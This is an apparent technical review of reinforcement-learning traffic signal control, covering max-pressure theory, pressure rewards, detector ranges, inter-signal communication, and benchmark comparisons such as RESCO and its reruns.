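The first assumption matters most because cars, unlike radio packets, take up significant space. Suppose a main road with 30 cars leads into a short road that holds 10 and is already full. The pressure is 20, so the main road gets the green ahead of a side road with 12 cars and an empty road ahead. But the cars on the main road cannot move, and the green time is lost. The original theory leaves out spillback, which causes this loss.

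Later work has partly closed the gap. Levin lists one controller for roads with limited room, whose guarantee covers less demand, and two controllers, from 2019 and 2021, that have the full guarantee under more realistic models of traffic flow. Nobody has proved the full guarantee for the most realistic models, which simulate how each driver follows the car ahead.

Even when every assumption holds, the result does not guarantee short delays. A network that settles at 5,000 waiting vehicles is as stable as one that settles at 50, and a single car on a quiet side street may wait a very long time. Levin also notes that a well-designed fixed-time plan could achieve the same throughput and might have lower delay. The advantage of max-pressure is that it doesn't require knowing the demand.

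Max-pressure has mostly performed well in simulations. Levin's review lists 17 comparisons with other controls on realistic roads, and max-pressure improved at least one measure, such as delay or queue length, in 14 of them. In one of those 14, on a Los Angeles corridor, a fixed plan still had lower delays, although max-pressure handled heavy congestion better.

If the goal is throughput, the theory implies that much of the coordination independent learners need requires only the queues on adjacent roads. The signals do not have to exchange plans or know what is happening across the city. *Back-pressure traffic signal control* (2014) identifies the method's key benefit as allowing fully distributed control using only local information, which includes information about the outgoing roads.

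Delay is harder to reduce. Levin points out that max-pressure responds to the number of cars on a road but doesn't detect whether they form a platoon. It may cut a platoon in two as soon as a side queue grows longer than the part of the platoon that hasn't yet crossed.

### Pressure as a reward

A learning agent can use pressure while looking further ahead than max-pressure does. *PressLight* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides the number of vehicles on each lane by the number it can hold, and defines a movement's pressure as the incoming lane's fraction minus the outgoing lane's. In the example with the full road, suppose the main and side roads can each hold 40 cars. The main road's pressure is then 30/40 − 10/10 = −0.25 and the side road's is 12/40 − 0 = 0.3, so the side road correctly gets the green.

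The agent's reward is minus the sum of the absolute pressures at its intersection. If all lanes have the same capacity and pressure is counted in cars, the earlier example with queues of 12, 9, 5 and 0 has pressures of 3 and 5, so the reward is −8. If a green lets 3 cars through on the main road, its pressure becomes 9 − 12 = −3 and the reward stays at −8. If it lets 3 cars through on the side road, that pressure becomes 2 − 3 = −1 and the reward improves to −4. An own-queue reward would be the same in both cases, because 3 cars leave the incoming lanes either way.

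Wei and colleagues argue that the best policy for this reward also keeps queues stable on a main road with limited room, if the side streets have unlimited room. A trained network may not find that policy. They also equate high throughput with short travel times, which holds only under certain conditions.

In CityFlow experiments, PressLight had the shortest travel time in all ten tests on main roads, four with synthetic traffic and six with traffic data from Jinan, State College and Manhattan. On the State College road, the average was 92 seconds, compared with 223 for max-pressure and 339 for IntelliLight, a learner with a mixed reward and no information about its neighbours. Max-pressure's guarantee does not cover travel time, and it was slower than a fixed-time plan on two of the six real roads. In Jinan, the average was 567 seconds with max-pressure and 317 with the fixed-time plan.

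The PressLight agents also coordinated without exchanging messages. Wei and colleagues simulated six signals about 300 metres apart on a road with steady one-way traffic at 10 metres per second. The agents learned to start each green about 30 seconds after the one before, as in the ideal green wave. They matched the green wave's travel time, and no other method did. On the Jinan road, which has two-way traffic, most vehicles also passed without stopping.

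Chen and colleagues later used pressure in MPLight, but changed the agents' input and reward together. Wei and colleagues changed them one at a time, which helps to separate the effect of a selfish reward from that of missing information. The table shows average travel times in seconds on a six-signal road in heavy traffic.

| Agent | Steady demand | Demand with a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming lanes only, mixed reward | 233 | 258 |
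| Also counts vehicles on outgoing lanes | 202 | 281 |
| Also measures where vehicles are along the lane | 200 | 196 |
| Same input, pressure reward | 160 | 185 |

With steady demand, the pressure reward accounted for 40 of the 73 seconds saved, and seeing the outgoing lanes accounted for most of the rest. With a peak in demand, the reward saved only 12 seconds, and counting the vehicles on outgoing lanes made things worse at first. These savings may depend on the order of the changes, since Wei and colleagues did not try the pressure reward on an agent with less information. But when demand had a peak, knowing where the cars were along the lane saved 85 seconds, about seven times as much as the pressure reward.

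## What an agent cannot see, and when a message supplies it

In the PressLight experiments, agents facing a peak in demand gained more from knowing where vehicles were along the lane than from a better reward, and they observed those positions on their own roads. More information of this kind is available at neighbouring intersections, but an agent can get it only over a communication link, which costs money and sometimes fails. Whether a city needs the link depends on whether the agent could learn the same facts another way.

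### Four facts out of view

Loop detectors, which are coils of wire under the road surface, register vehicles at a single point. As *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) notes, they show neither the full length of a queue nor the traffic on its way. Cameras reach further, but an agent that watches only its own incoming lanes can still miss things that a neighbour knows:

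- A platoon has just left the upstream signal and will arrive in less than half a minute.
- The road ahead is nearly full.
- The neighbour is about to switch phase, which will change how many cars arrive.
- A crash or a broken-down lorry has blocked a road further away.

Jiang, Qin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control through Universal Communication Method*, argue that the list is shorter for an agent that counts only its own queues. They split the number of vehicles on a lane after the next step into three parts:

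n′ = n − m + l

Here n is the number of cars on the lane now, m the number that will leave, and l the number that will arrive. If 6 cars are on the lane, 4 leave and 3 arrive, 5 remain. The agent counts n itself, and m follows from n and the agent's own phase, so only l depends on events elsewhere. The same holds at every later step, so an agent that knew all future arrivals could compute its whole return with no other outside information. A neighbour's queues and phases matter only because they determine l.

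The argument assumes that no road ever fills up and that no car crosses an entire road within one 10-second step. The first assumption removes the second item on the list. If the road ahead is full, m also depends on a queue that the agent may not see. An agent whose reward includes its neighbours' queues also needs more information.

### A green wave with short and long detectors

Suppose two signals stand 300 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h. A platoon that leaves the first signal reaches the second after about 22 seconds. At that moment the second signal is showing green to a side street, and three cars are waiting on the main road.

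To let the platoon pass without stopping, the second agent must choose the main road at least 9 seconds before the platoon arrives, because the yellow light takes 3 seconds and the three waiting cars need about 2 seconds each to move off. The agent makes a decision every 10 seconds, and the platoon can appear at any point between two decisions.

| What the agent detects | Warning | Warning left at the next decision | Chance that the agent can switch in time |
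|---|---|---|---|
| Cars within 50 m | 3.6 s | 3.6 s at most, often none | 0% |
| Cars within 200 m | 14.4 s | 4.4 to 14.4 s | 54% |
| Cars on the whole 300 m road | 21.6 s | 11.6 to 21.6 s | 100% |

With the 50-metre range that Chu and colleagues assumed, the warning is shorter than one decision step, so in 64% of cases the platoon reaches the stop line before the agent decides again. The 200-metre range in the main RESCO comparison gives the agent enough warning about half the time. To have 9 seconds left at every decision, the agent needs 19 seconds of warning, or a range of about 264 metres.

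If the first signal sends a message when the platoon sets off, the next signal gets the same 21.6 seconds of advance notice as it would from a detector covering the whole road. In this case the city can choose between a communication link and longer-range detection.

On a short block, a longer detector can't give an agent much warning. If the signals were 100 metres apart, even a detector covering the entire road would give only 7.2 seconds. For more warning, the agent would need to know about cars before they passed the upstream signal, either from a message or from a camera pointed at the upstream intersection. Longer detectors on the incoming roads also don't show that the road ahead is full or that there is a crash two blocks away. No detector can register a phase that the neighbour has not yet chosen.

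### How far detectors need to reach

Shams and Day (2023), in *Impact of Sensing Range on Real-Time Adaptive Control of Signalized Intersections*, tested six sensing ranges from 165 to 2,000 feet (50 to 610 metres) on a simulated road with three signals and a speed of 45 mph. They used two controllers that do not learn. The self-organising algorithm extends the main road's green when detectors show a platoon coming. The phase allocation algorithm calculates the order and length of phases that should cause the least delay to the vehicles it detects.

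With a range of 165 feet, the phase allocation algorithm had about 3 seconds of warning and sometimes did worse than conventional coordinated signals. Up to 330 feet, the self-organising algorithm made no difference, because ordinary detectors already covered that stretch. Both algorithms beat the coordinated signals from 660 feet, which is 10 seconds of travel. To match or beat signals that respond to local traffic, they needed 1,000 to 1,500 feet, or 15 to 23 seconds. Beyond that they gained little, and in one scenario the self-organising algorithm got slightly worse between 1,500 and 2,000 feet, because longer greens on the main road kept side traffic waiting.

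These ranges match the green-wave calculation fairly well. The signals were not completely separate, since the self-organising algorithm used its neighbours' cycle lengths and the other algorithm received regular requests to favour the main road. But Shams and Day changed only the range, so the improvement came from detecting vehicles earlier.

Counting more distant vehicles does not always help a learning agent. *Expression might be enough* (2021) compared agents that counted moving vehicles within 100 metres, within 200 metres, along the whole lane, or within an "effective range" that is shorter when the agent makes decisions more often. The effective range gave the best results. Agents that counted every moving vehicle did worse than similar agents that counted none. The roads in Jinan and Hangzhou were 400 to 800 metres long, so a total for the whole lane mixes cars that will arrive during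 the next phase with cars that are a minute away. An agent that counts cars along the whole lane therefore also needs to know where they are.

### Memory and prediction

An agent can sometimes infer what it cannot see. For example, if the upstream signal repeats a 90-second cycle and the last platoon arrived 70 seconds ago, an agent with a recurrent network can remember past arrivals and expect the next platoon in about 20 seconds. It can do this with short detectors and no communication link to the upstream intersection.

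An agent can use memory to predict arrivals well if the upstream signal follows a regular pattern. Once that signal adapts its phases to the traffic, the last platoon is a poor predictor of the next. Incidents are unpredictable, although the agent may see their effects later as an unusually empty road.

*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts arrivals from another source, the routes that drivers enter into navigation systems. In its example, two cars wait on the north–south road and one on the west–east road, so an agent that considers only the cars already waiting gives green to north–south. If four more cars will arrive on the west–east road within 30 seconds, that road is the better choice.

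The program runs a simplified simulation of each vehicle's trip from its planned route and departure time. When a vehicle enters a lane, a trained model estimates how long it will take to cross, based on the lane's length and traffic, and the program adds the wait at the signal. Xu and colleagues use the resulting forecast for each lane in the agent's input, its reward and its estimate of the return.

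Whenever a signal changes its plan, some of the predicted arrivals become wrong, and recalculating the whole forecast took 48 minutes on the New York network. Xu and colleagues cut this to 0.6 minutes by recalculating only the affected vehicles and stopping as soon as the forecast was long enough. They report better signal control than existing methods and training that was more than 30 times faster.

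Route data can reveal traffic that no neighbouring signal has detected yet, such as a crowd on its way to a concert. An intersection still needs a communication link, because the data comes from navigation companies or vehicles, and forecasting arrivals requires the phases of the signals along the route.

Data from connected vehicles, which transmit their own positions, also covers only some drivers. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) tested agents that detect only these vehicles. Compared with an agent that detected every vehicle, they lost 50% to 80% of performance when fewer than 10% of vehicles were connected, and less than 20% once the share reached 40% to 50%. *The Real Deal* (2022), a review of obstacles to using learned controllers on real streets, notes that the share of connected vehicles is still low and recommends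 combining their data with data from ordinary detectors.

### Learned messages between two signals

The most direct comparison of agents with and without messages is in *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (Vanneste, de Borrekens and colleagues, 2021), which simulates only two intersections, on a shared road in SUMO. Each agent observes 26 numbers about its own intersection, including the speed and distance of the first vehicle on each of four lanes, the number of waiting vehicles and their waiting time.

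One pair of agents used independent Q-learning. The other pair used DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), in which each agent also sends the other a learned message of five numbers. During training, the receiver's error passes back through the message to the sender and updates the sender's network to make its messages more useful to the receiver.

Both pairs of agents learned from the same team reward, the negative of the average accumulated waiting time at the two intersections, so a selfish reward can't explain the difference between them. The agents trained for 35 million steps with randomly varying traffic, and Vanneste and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The best average reward was −1,555 with messages and −1,986 without. The researchers call this an 8% improvement, but by these figures the penalty was 22% smaller. Rewards also varied more between runs with messages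 (standard deviation 223, against 54 without).

Vanneste and colleagues tested whether agents trained with messages still use them, or whether the messages only help them learn a better policy. They replaced every message with the one an agent sends when its roads are empty. This made little difference in light traffic, but as traffic grew, these agents fell behind agents with real messages, which shows that they did rely on the messages. In the heaviest traffic they did worse than the independent learners, because they were acting on false reports of empty roads.

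Vanneste and colleagues did not test pairs with memory or different detectors, either of which might have produced some of the gain without a link.

### Messages when an agent already sees the road

Jiang and colleagues used CityFlow to test their argument about arrivals, comparing three versions of their method. In the first, each agent predicts how many cars it will send down each road in the next 10 seconds and sends the prediction to the neighbour at the other end. In the second, agents exchange learned messages of 32 numbers, and in the third they exchange nothing. The table shows average travel times in seconds.

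| Network | No messages | Learned messages | Predicted arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan | 336 | 331 | 325 |
| Hangzhou | 324 | 324 | 323 |
| New York | 187 | 181 | 181 |
| Shanghai 1 | 2,326 | 1,874 | 160 |
| Shanghai 2 | 210 | 225 | 208 |

On four of the five networks, the predicted arrivals saved between 0.4% and 3.3%. These agents already count every vehicle on their incoming roads, so the message adds information only about cars that have not yet entered those roads. On long roads, those cars are still many seconds from the intersection.

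The first Shanghai network is the exception. The agents without messages seem to have failed to learn at all there, as do most of the competing methods, whose travel times ranged from about 2,400 to 7,900 seconds. Jiang and colleagues trained each method four times and reported only the best run, so it is hard to tell whether the messages gave the agents information they lacked or made training more reliable.

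Communication can bring much larger gains when agents see less. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Representational Communication for Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control*, Bokade, Jin and Amato (2023) gave each agent a view of 50 metres and ran tests on a 4×4 grid and the seven-signal Pasubio district of Bologna. All the learning methods were versions of QMIX, so the agents shared weights and trained with a central network. The table shows average queue lengths.

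| Method | Share of the channel in use | 4×4 grid | Pasubio |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without messages | 0% | 29.6 | 35.7 |
| QMIX with DIAL messages | 100% | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| NDQ, which drops less useful parts of messages | 91–94% | 47.9 | 19.9 |
| QRC-TSC, which learns what to send to whom | 47–63% | 7.8 | 14.7 |
| Max-pressure | none | 24.3 | 39.5 |

On the grid, queues under QRC-TSC, the method Bokade and colleagues propose, were 74% shorter than under QMIX without messages, while queues under NDQ were 62% longer than under QMIX. These agents had the same short view, so how they used the communication link mattered as much as having one.

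Bokade and colleagues also took the trained QRC-TSC agents and forced them to send everything, nothing, or a random selection. All three did worse than the agents' learned choice of what to send. In Pasubio, sending everything did worse than sending a random selection or nothing. They suggest that redundant messages act as noise. But the agents had never trained with complete messages, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliar input.

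### Incidents that only one signal can detect

Turkcan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, proposes that messages improve a decision when the agent that acts cannot observe a fact it needs and another agent can observe it and send it. A road blocked halfway along fits this rule well. The downstream intersection detects that cars have stopped arriving, but the upstream signals, which could hold traffic back, detect nothing until the queue reaches them.

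Turkcan simulated this in SUMO on a 4×4 grid with 200-metre blocks. Each signal has a camera for its own intersection and runs a 90-second cycle with two phases, and it can move at most 5 seconds of green from one phase to the other per cycle. In each of 40 runs, one randomly chosen road segment lost capacity for 15 minutes of a simulated hour. Turkcan compared three hand-written controllers:

1. A fixed plan divides the green time evenly.
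2. A local controller adjusts the division to the queues and pedestrians that its own camera shows.
3. A communicating controller does the same and also exchanges queues and warnings with its neighbours. If a road that usually delivers at least five vehicles per cycle delivers almost none, the signal warns its neighbours, which pass the warning on, and signals along the affected road reduce the green time towards the blockage.

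The average delay per person was 157.0 seconds with the fixed plan, 118.1 with the local controller and 116.9 with the communicating one. Adapting to local traffic produced 97% of the total improvement, and messages reduced the delay by a further 1.2 seconds. Messages helped more in the ten worst runs, where the average delay was 224.9 seconds with them and 238.4 without. In one run they saved 126 seconds.

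Turkcan also tried a controller that received the true place and time of each blockage and held traffic back accordingly. Its average delay was 124.5 seconds, longer than with no messages, so responding to a warning can add more delay than it prevents.

A harder test had 70 scenarios, each with three 25-minute blockages at once. Messages cut the communicating controller's delay by 2.1 seconds on average. In a "severe subset" of ten scenarios, Turkcan reports a saving of 48.2 seconds, from 379.3 to 331.2. Those ten savings add up to 482 seconds, but the total over all 70 scenarios is only about 147. Messages must therefore have added about 5.6 seconds of delay per person on average in the other 60.

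Turkcan then replaced the hand-written controllers with small language models trained to imitate the communicating controller. In the severe subset, receiving each other's messages reduced their delay by 19 to 28 seconds. Over all 70 scenarios, messages reduced the largest model's delay by 11.4 seconds, with a standard error of 6.9, and the other two models showed no clear gain. All three models were trained with messages, so the comparison does not show how well a model trained without them would do.

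Turkcan's cases in which the acting agent could already see what it needed come from a game, not from traffic. Agents in the game move on a grid and see the squares around them, and their scores were practically the same with and without messages. A similar test could be run in traffic by giving the upstream signals cameras that cover the blocked road and checking whether the benefit of messages disappears.

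### What a link costs

A link adds equipment costs, and its messages can arrive late. In the green-wave example, the second agent needs 19 seconds of warning, and the message from the first signal gives it just over 21. If the message is 10 seconds late, the chance of switching in time falls from 100% to 26%, leaving the agent worse off than with only its own 200-metre detector.

Many studies assume perfect communication. *HALO* (2025), in which a higher-level agent guides every intersection in a city, requires the guidance to reach them all at the same moment. The paper lists delays, lost packets and failed sensors as limitations that still need testing.

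Links also allow errors to spread, because a signal that sends false warnings after a fault or an attack can disrupt its neighbours. Turkcan tested a rule that agents act on a warning only if two different intersections report the same road within two cycles. With this rule, one compromised intersection that sent false warnings every cycle had no effect on the others. The rule also delays genuine warnings, and it would not stop two compromised neighbours.

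Detectors also fail, which is an argument for linking intersections. According to *The Real Deal*, detectors become less accurate in bad weather, and video detectors also have trouble at night and on fast roads. But a signal with a failed detector can use other data without communicating with its neighbours. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a controller that uses data from connected vehicles where fixed detectors are missing. It still worked when only some intersections had detectors, and did better as more had them.

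### Blind lanes and unreliable links

*HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of failure together. It used CityFlow to simulate two districts of Hangzhou: Xiasha, with 9 signals on 400-metre roads, and Gudang, with 16 signals on 600-metre roads. At the start of each simulated hour, every lane had a 0% to 40% chance of being hidden from the agent, which then received a count of zero for that lane for the entire hour.

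An agent cannot tell a mistaken queue reading of zero from an empty lane. This is probably the most harmful kind of error, since *The Real Deal* reports that controllers cope well with moderate overestimates of a queue and can even benefit from them.

In HALight, each agent chooses its phase in four steps.

1. The agent combines its own counts with the messages that its neighbours sent in the previous step, and turns them into a short list of numbers.
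2. It gathers the same kind of list from each adjacent intersection and gives more weight to those that matter more at the moment.
3. From the result it calculates a message of eight numbers, which it sends to its neighbours and also uses itself.
4. A recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps takes the message and the agent's own counts and chooses the phase.

Each agent has its own weights, and a central critic guides training. The agents update one after another in random order, and each update accounts for the earlier agents' changes.

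Hu and colleagues gave every learning method in the comparison a memory. The most informative baseline is Het-MAPPO-RNN, which also has separate agents and a central critic but no messages. No baseline was strictly independent, since all trained with shared weights or a central critic. The table shows average travel times in seconds with 0%, 20% and 40% of lanes blind.

| Network and demand | Fixed plan | Memory only: 0% | 20% | 40% | Memory and messages: 0% | 20% | 40% |
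|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiasha, moderate | 197 | 184 | 197 | 193 | 183 | 190 | 192 |
| Xiasha, high | 212 | 189 | 211 | 210 | 189 | 199 | 208 |
| Gudang, moderate | 308 | 296 | 303 | 305 | 295 | 302 | 305 |
| Gudang, high | 333 | 305 | 314 | 317 | 304 | 313 | 314 |

When agents could see every lane, messages shortened the average trip by less than a second. When 20% to 40% of lanes were hidden, messages shortened it by 0.3 to 11.7 seconds, with the largest reductions in Xiasha. But they offset only a small part of the delay caused by hiding lanes. In Gudang with high demand, hiding 40% of lanes added 12.2 seconds to the average trip without messages and 10.2 seconds with them.

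Travel times usually varied less with messages. In Xiasha with high demand and 20% of lanes blind, the standard deviation of travel time was 9 seconds for HALight and 46 seconds for Het-MAPPO-RNN. Methods with shared weights were much more fragile. In Gudang with high demand and 20% of lanes blind, a recurrent Q-learner with shared weights had a travel time of 360 seconds, worse than the fixed plan, and at 40% it did not converge.

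How much messages appear to help depends heavily on the baseline. HAPPO-RNN updates its agents one after another, as HALight does, but without messages. In Gudang with high demand and 40% of lanes blind, it took 392 seconds, 77 seconds longer than HALight. HALight was 2.6 seconds faster than Het-MAPPO-RNN, which updates its agents separately. So messages made up for a training scheme that performs badly with blind lanes, but a simpler scheme with only memory did almost as well.

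When Hu and colleagues also removed the memory but kept the messages, waiting times in Xiasha became longer and less consistent, especially with high demand. In another test, all lanes on one side of an intersection lost detection at once, as they might when a single camera fails. HALight had the shortest queues, and its advantage was clearest in heavy traffic.

The final tests used an unreliable link in Gudang, with high demand and 40% of lanes blind. The agents had trained with a perfect link. Up to half of the messages were lost, messages arrived up to five decision steps late, or agents sent them only once every two to five steps. Travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds in every case.

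This is reassuring about the link, but it also suggests that the messages did not help agents time their green lights. A five-step delay is 50 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h crosses a 600-metre road in 43 seconds, so the most delayed messages would have described cars that had already arrived. The messages more likely carried slow-changing information, such as how busy a neighbouring road was. The tests dropped at most 50% of messages, so they do not cover a link that is down for hours.

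## Benchmarks in which independent learners did best

In the HALight tests, messages between agents saved less than a second per trip when agents could see every lane. A 2021 experiment by Ault and Sharon is still the strongest evidence that traffic signals can learn well on their own. On models of two real cities, agents that shared nothing beat two well-known methods built for coordination. Newer coordinated methods have since done better on some of the same roads.

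### The RESCO tests

RESCO takes its roads and traffic from two SUMO models, of Cologne and Ingolstadt, that transport researchers already used. From each city, Ault and Sharon took a single intersection, a corridor along a main road (3 signals in Cologne, 7 in Ingolstadt), and a congested downtown region (8 signals in Cologne, 21 in Ingolstadt).

They compared four learning methods:

- IDQN gives each intersection its own Q-network, which receives data only from that intersection's lanes. Convolutional layers combine the lanes that belong to the same incoming road. The reward is minus the total waiting time at the intersection.
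- IPPO uses the same network with a different output layer and trains it with PPO.
- MPLight combines a pressure reward with shared weights.
- FMA2C adds regional managers to MA2C and trains them to improve the flow through their regions.

All agents had the same 200-metre detection range. Ault and Sharon ran every test with five random seeds and kept each algorithm's settings the same across all six tasks. IDQN and MPLight used a software library's default settings almost unchanged, IPPO used the library's settings for Atari video games, and FMA2C used the settings published with MA2C. The table shows average delay in seconds.

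| Task | Signals | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, single intersection | 1 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 7 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
| Ingolstadt region | 21 | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, single intersection | 1 | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne corridor | 3 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne region | 8 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

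An independent learner had the lowest delay in every task. In the Ingolstadt region, drivers lost 52% more time under FMA2C than under IDQN. In the Cologne corridor, FMA2C's delay was only 1.4 seconds longer.

On the single intersections, where there are no neighbours to coordinate with, MPLight and FMA2C still had 10% to 32% more delay than IDQN. Part of their disadvantage on the larger networks therefore probably comes from weaker control of individual intersections rather than from coordination.

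### Best episodes and final episodes

The table reports each method's best training episode, averaged over the five seeds, rather than its performance at the end of training. This matters most for the unstable methods. MPLight's delay of 78.2 seconds in the Ingolstadt region comes from episode 64, but its training later diverged and the delay ended above 200 seconds. IPPO has the lowest delay in four of the six tasks, but it failed to converge in the Ingolstadt region and the Cologne corridor, and it settled on much worse policies at the single Cologne intersection.

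The best-episode figures have some value, since an engineer can save the weights from that episode, but the best of many noisy episodes overstates the policy's performance. IPPO and FMA2C also trained for about 14 times as many episodes as IDQN and MPLight, which gave them more chances of a lucky result. In the last ten episodes of training, IDQN beat all the other methods in every task except the Cologne region, where IPPO still did well.

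MPLight's one advantage was that it reached its best episode in 30% to 80% of the time IDQN needed, although its result was usually worse.

### A synthetic grid where FMA2C won

Before the main comparison, Ault and Sharon checked their versions of MPLight and FMA2C against the published results. On a symmetric 4×4 grid, MPLight beat max-pressure control by 11%, close to the 13% that Chen and colleagues had reported.

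The study in which independent learners did best on real streets also found a large advantage for coordination. On a different 4×4 grid, where two-lane main streets cross one-lane avenues, the coordinated method FMA2C beat IDQN by 44% and greedy control by 20%. Ma and Wu, who developed FMA2C, had reported gains of 19% and 4% on a similar grid.

Ault and Sharon warn against ranking methods by these runs because each method kept the detectors its developers had assumed, so IDQN and FMA2C may not have had the same information about traffic. They also argue that synthetic grids are a poor guide to how methods perform on realistic roads, and they doubt that real networks would pose the same coordination problems as these grids.

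### Nine general-purpose algorithms

MPLight and FMA2C are only two ways to coordinate signals. In a 2022 follow-up, *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon tested methods developed for cooperation in general. They used EPyMARL, a code collection of nine algorithms that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues published with *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020).

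Three of the nine algorithms are independent versions of Q-learning, A2C and PPO. In EPyMARL, the independent A2C agents use only their own observations, unlike the IA2C agents of Chu and colleagues. The other six use centralised training with decentralised execution. They are VDN, QMIX and four methods with a central critic (COMA, MADDPG, MAA2C and MAPPO).

Ault and Sharon ran all nine algorithms on the two corridors and the two regions with ten seeds, and compared them with the methods in RESCO. They took the settings from the earlier publications but had to change the training. EPyMARL normally runs several simulations at once over millions of steps, and its algorithms learn from whole episodes. Traffic studies usually train for only hundreds of episodes, and a RESCO episode has 360 decisions. Ault and Sharon therefore ran one simulation at a time and updated the Q-learning methods after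 every decision and the actor-critic methods after every ten, which is less than two minutes of traffic.

The results varied between networks:

- In the Ingolstadt region, only independent learners converged: IDQN from RESCO, and the A2C and PPO versions from EPyMARL.
- In the Cologne region, the independent methods all performed similarly, and VDN did about as well as IDQN. MAA2C and MADDPG got stuck at inferior policies.
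- In the Cologne corridor, no algorithm improved on a fixed-time plan, and the differences between the algorithms were not significant.

QMIX and COMA failed to converge on all four networks. Ault and Sharon suspect the default settings caused this and suggest tuning them.

IDQN also did much better than EPyMARL's three independent methods. Ault and Sharon attribute this mainly to IDQN's input, which combines lanes by road, and to its local reward. EPyMARL's algorithms commonly learn from a single global reward, and the independent ones are not strictly independent when they do. Credit assignment under a global reward gets harder with more signals, which could also help explain why VDN worked in the Cologne region but not in the much larger Ingolstadt region.

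### The claim about 19 of 25 tasks

Ault and Sharon add that their results match the original EPyMARL study by Papoudakis and colleagues, in which they count independent methods as best in 19 of 25 tasks. That count may include ties, because the study marks the highest score in each task and also every algorithm that is not significantly different from it. Ault and Sharon do not state whether they included ties, which can make the count much higher.

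The tasks also differ from traffic control. Six of the 25 are small matrix games for two agents: the climbing game and five versions of a similar game with penalties. The others have at most ten agents and involve moving objects, fighting StarCraft battles, collecting food and carrying shelves in a warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each environment, which Ault and Sharon did not do for traffic.

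Algorithm rankings from one set of games often don't hold even in other games. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many algorithms considered best on StarCraft and a football game can do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks. So the count adds little to the evidence from traffic simulations.

### Why the independent learners may have won

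Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight diverged because it used one set of weights for very different intersections. It worked well on networks whose intersections were similar. Real networks have many irregular junctions. In the Ingolstadt region, for example, 17 of the 21 signals are at three-way junctions and 4 are at four-way junctions, according to *Unicorn* (2025), which introduces a newer coordinated method.

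Shared weights can still work on irregular networks. Unicorn also uses one set of weights for all intersections, and it learned well in Ingolstadt. Its input includes the movements each phase serves and the length and lane count of the roads, so the network can adjust its behaviour to the intersection. MPLight's failure is better evidence of a weakness in its own design than of one in shared weights generally.

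Ault and Sharon's other explanation is that IDQN and IPPO process lane data efficiently. They partly tested this by giving MPLight the same measurements as IDQN in addition to pressure. In most cases this did not help, although it allowed MPLight to converge at the single Ingolstadt intersection, where the standard version had failed. The way the network combines lane data may therefore matter more than which data it receives. This advantage has nothing to do with independence, and Ault and Sharon recommend trying it in coordinated methods too.

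The lack of tuning is a serious objection, though it applies to all the methods. IDQN may tolerate default settings better than the others. That would be useful for a city that can't afford a long search for good settings, but it would not show that coordination has no value. The failures of QMIX and COMA are even less informative, since a method that never converges can't show how much its shared information helps.

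The RESCO comparison also breaks the rule that two runs should differ in only one information channel. IDQN and FMA2C differ in their algorithm, network, input and reward, and in whether managers guide them. Any of these differences could explain why FMA2C loses by 31 seconds in the Ingolstadt region.

Finally, some of the networks leave little room for coordination to help. Ault and Sharon note that signals in the Ingolstadt region can be far apart, which reduces their influence on each other. In the Cologne region, traffic is light enough for very simple rules to do well. In a 2025 rerun by Nguyen and colleagues, greedy control averaged a travel time of 85 seconds there, compared with 86 for IDQN, so the network is a weak test of what independent learners miss.

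### Reruns of the original four methods

The 2025 rerun used RESCO's networks and the 4×4 grid on which Ault and Sharon had checked MPLight. Nguyen and colleagues also ran each test with two random incidents per simulated hour, which blocked one or more lanes. They averaged the best ten consecutive episodes for IDQN and MPLight and the best 100 for IPPO and FMA2C, so a single lucky episode affected the results less than in RESCO. The table shows average travel times in seconds, without incidents and then with them.

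| Network | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne corridor | 92 / 150 | 115 / 190 | 111 / 179 | 88 / 127 | fixed-time, 76 / 117 |
| Cologne region | 86 / 102 | 111 / 178 | 99 / 107 | 98 / 109 | greedy, 85 / 93 |
| Ingolstadt region | 243 / 263 | 310 / 337 | 285 / 307 | 253 / 282 | fixed-time, 295 / 309 |
| 4×4 grid | 146 / 192 | 224 / 271 | 160 / 187 | 216 / 234 | greedy, 145 / 161 |

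Without incidents, IDQN was the best learner on three of the four networks, and FMA2C was slightly faster in the Cologne corridor. IPPO had been the best or second-best method on all of RESCO's corridors and regions, but here it was the slowest learner on all four networks. The comparison favours IDQN because IPPO and FMA2C were not tuned.

A fixed-time plan or greedy control beat every learner on three of the four networks. Learning clearly helped only in the Ingolstadt region, where IDQN saved 52 seconds compared with the fixed plan.

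In the Cologne corridor, FMA2C was 3 seconds faster than IDQN in normal traffic and 23 seconds faster when incidents blocked roads. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that FMA2C is the most robust method because incidents hurt its learning least, compared with its own performance in normal traffic. In the Ingolstadt region, though, IDQN was still 19 seconds faster than FMA2C with incidents.

### Newer coordinated methods

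*CoSLight* (2024) introduced a method in which each agent learns which other intersections to work with and uses information from them. In the Cologne region, the method barely shortened the average trip, which took 90.5 seconds compared with 90.9 under IPPO. On the avenue grid, it cut the average trip from 431 seconds to 364, or 16%.

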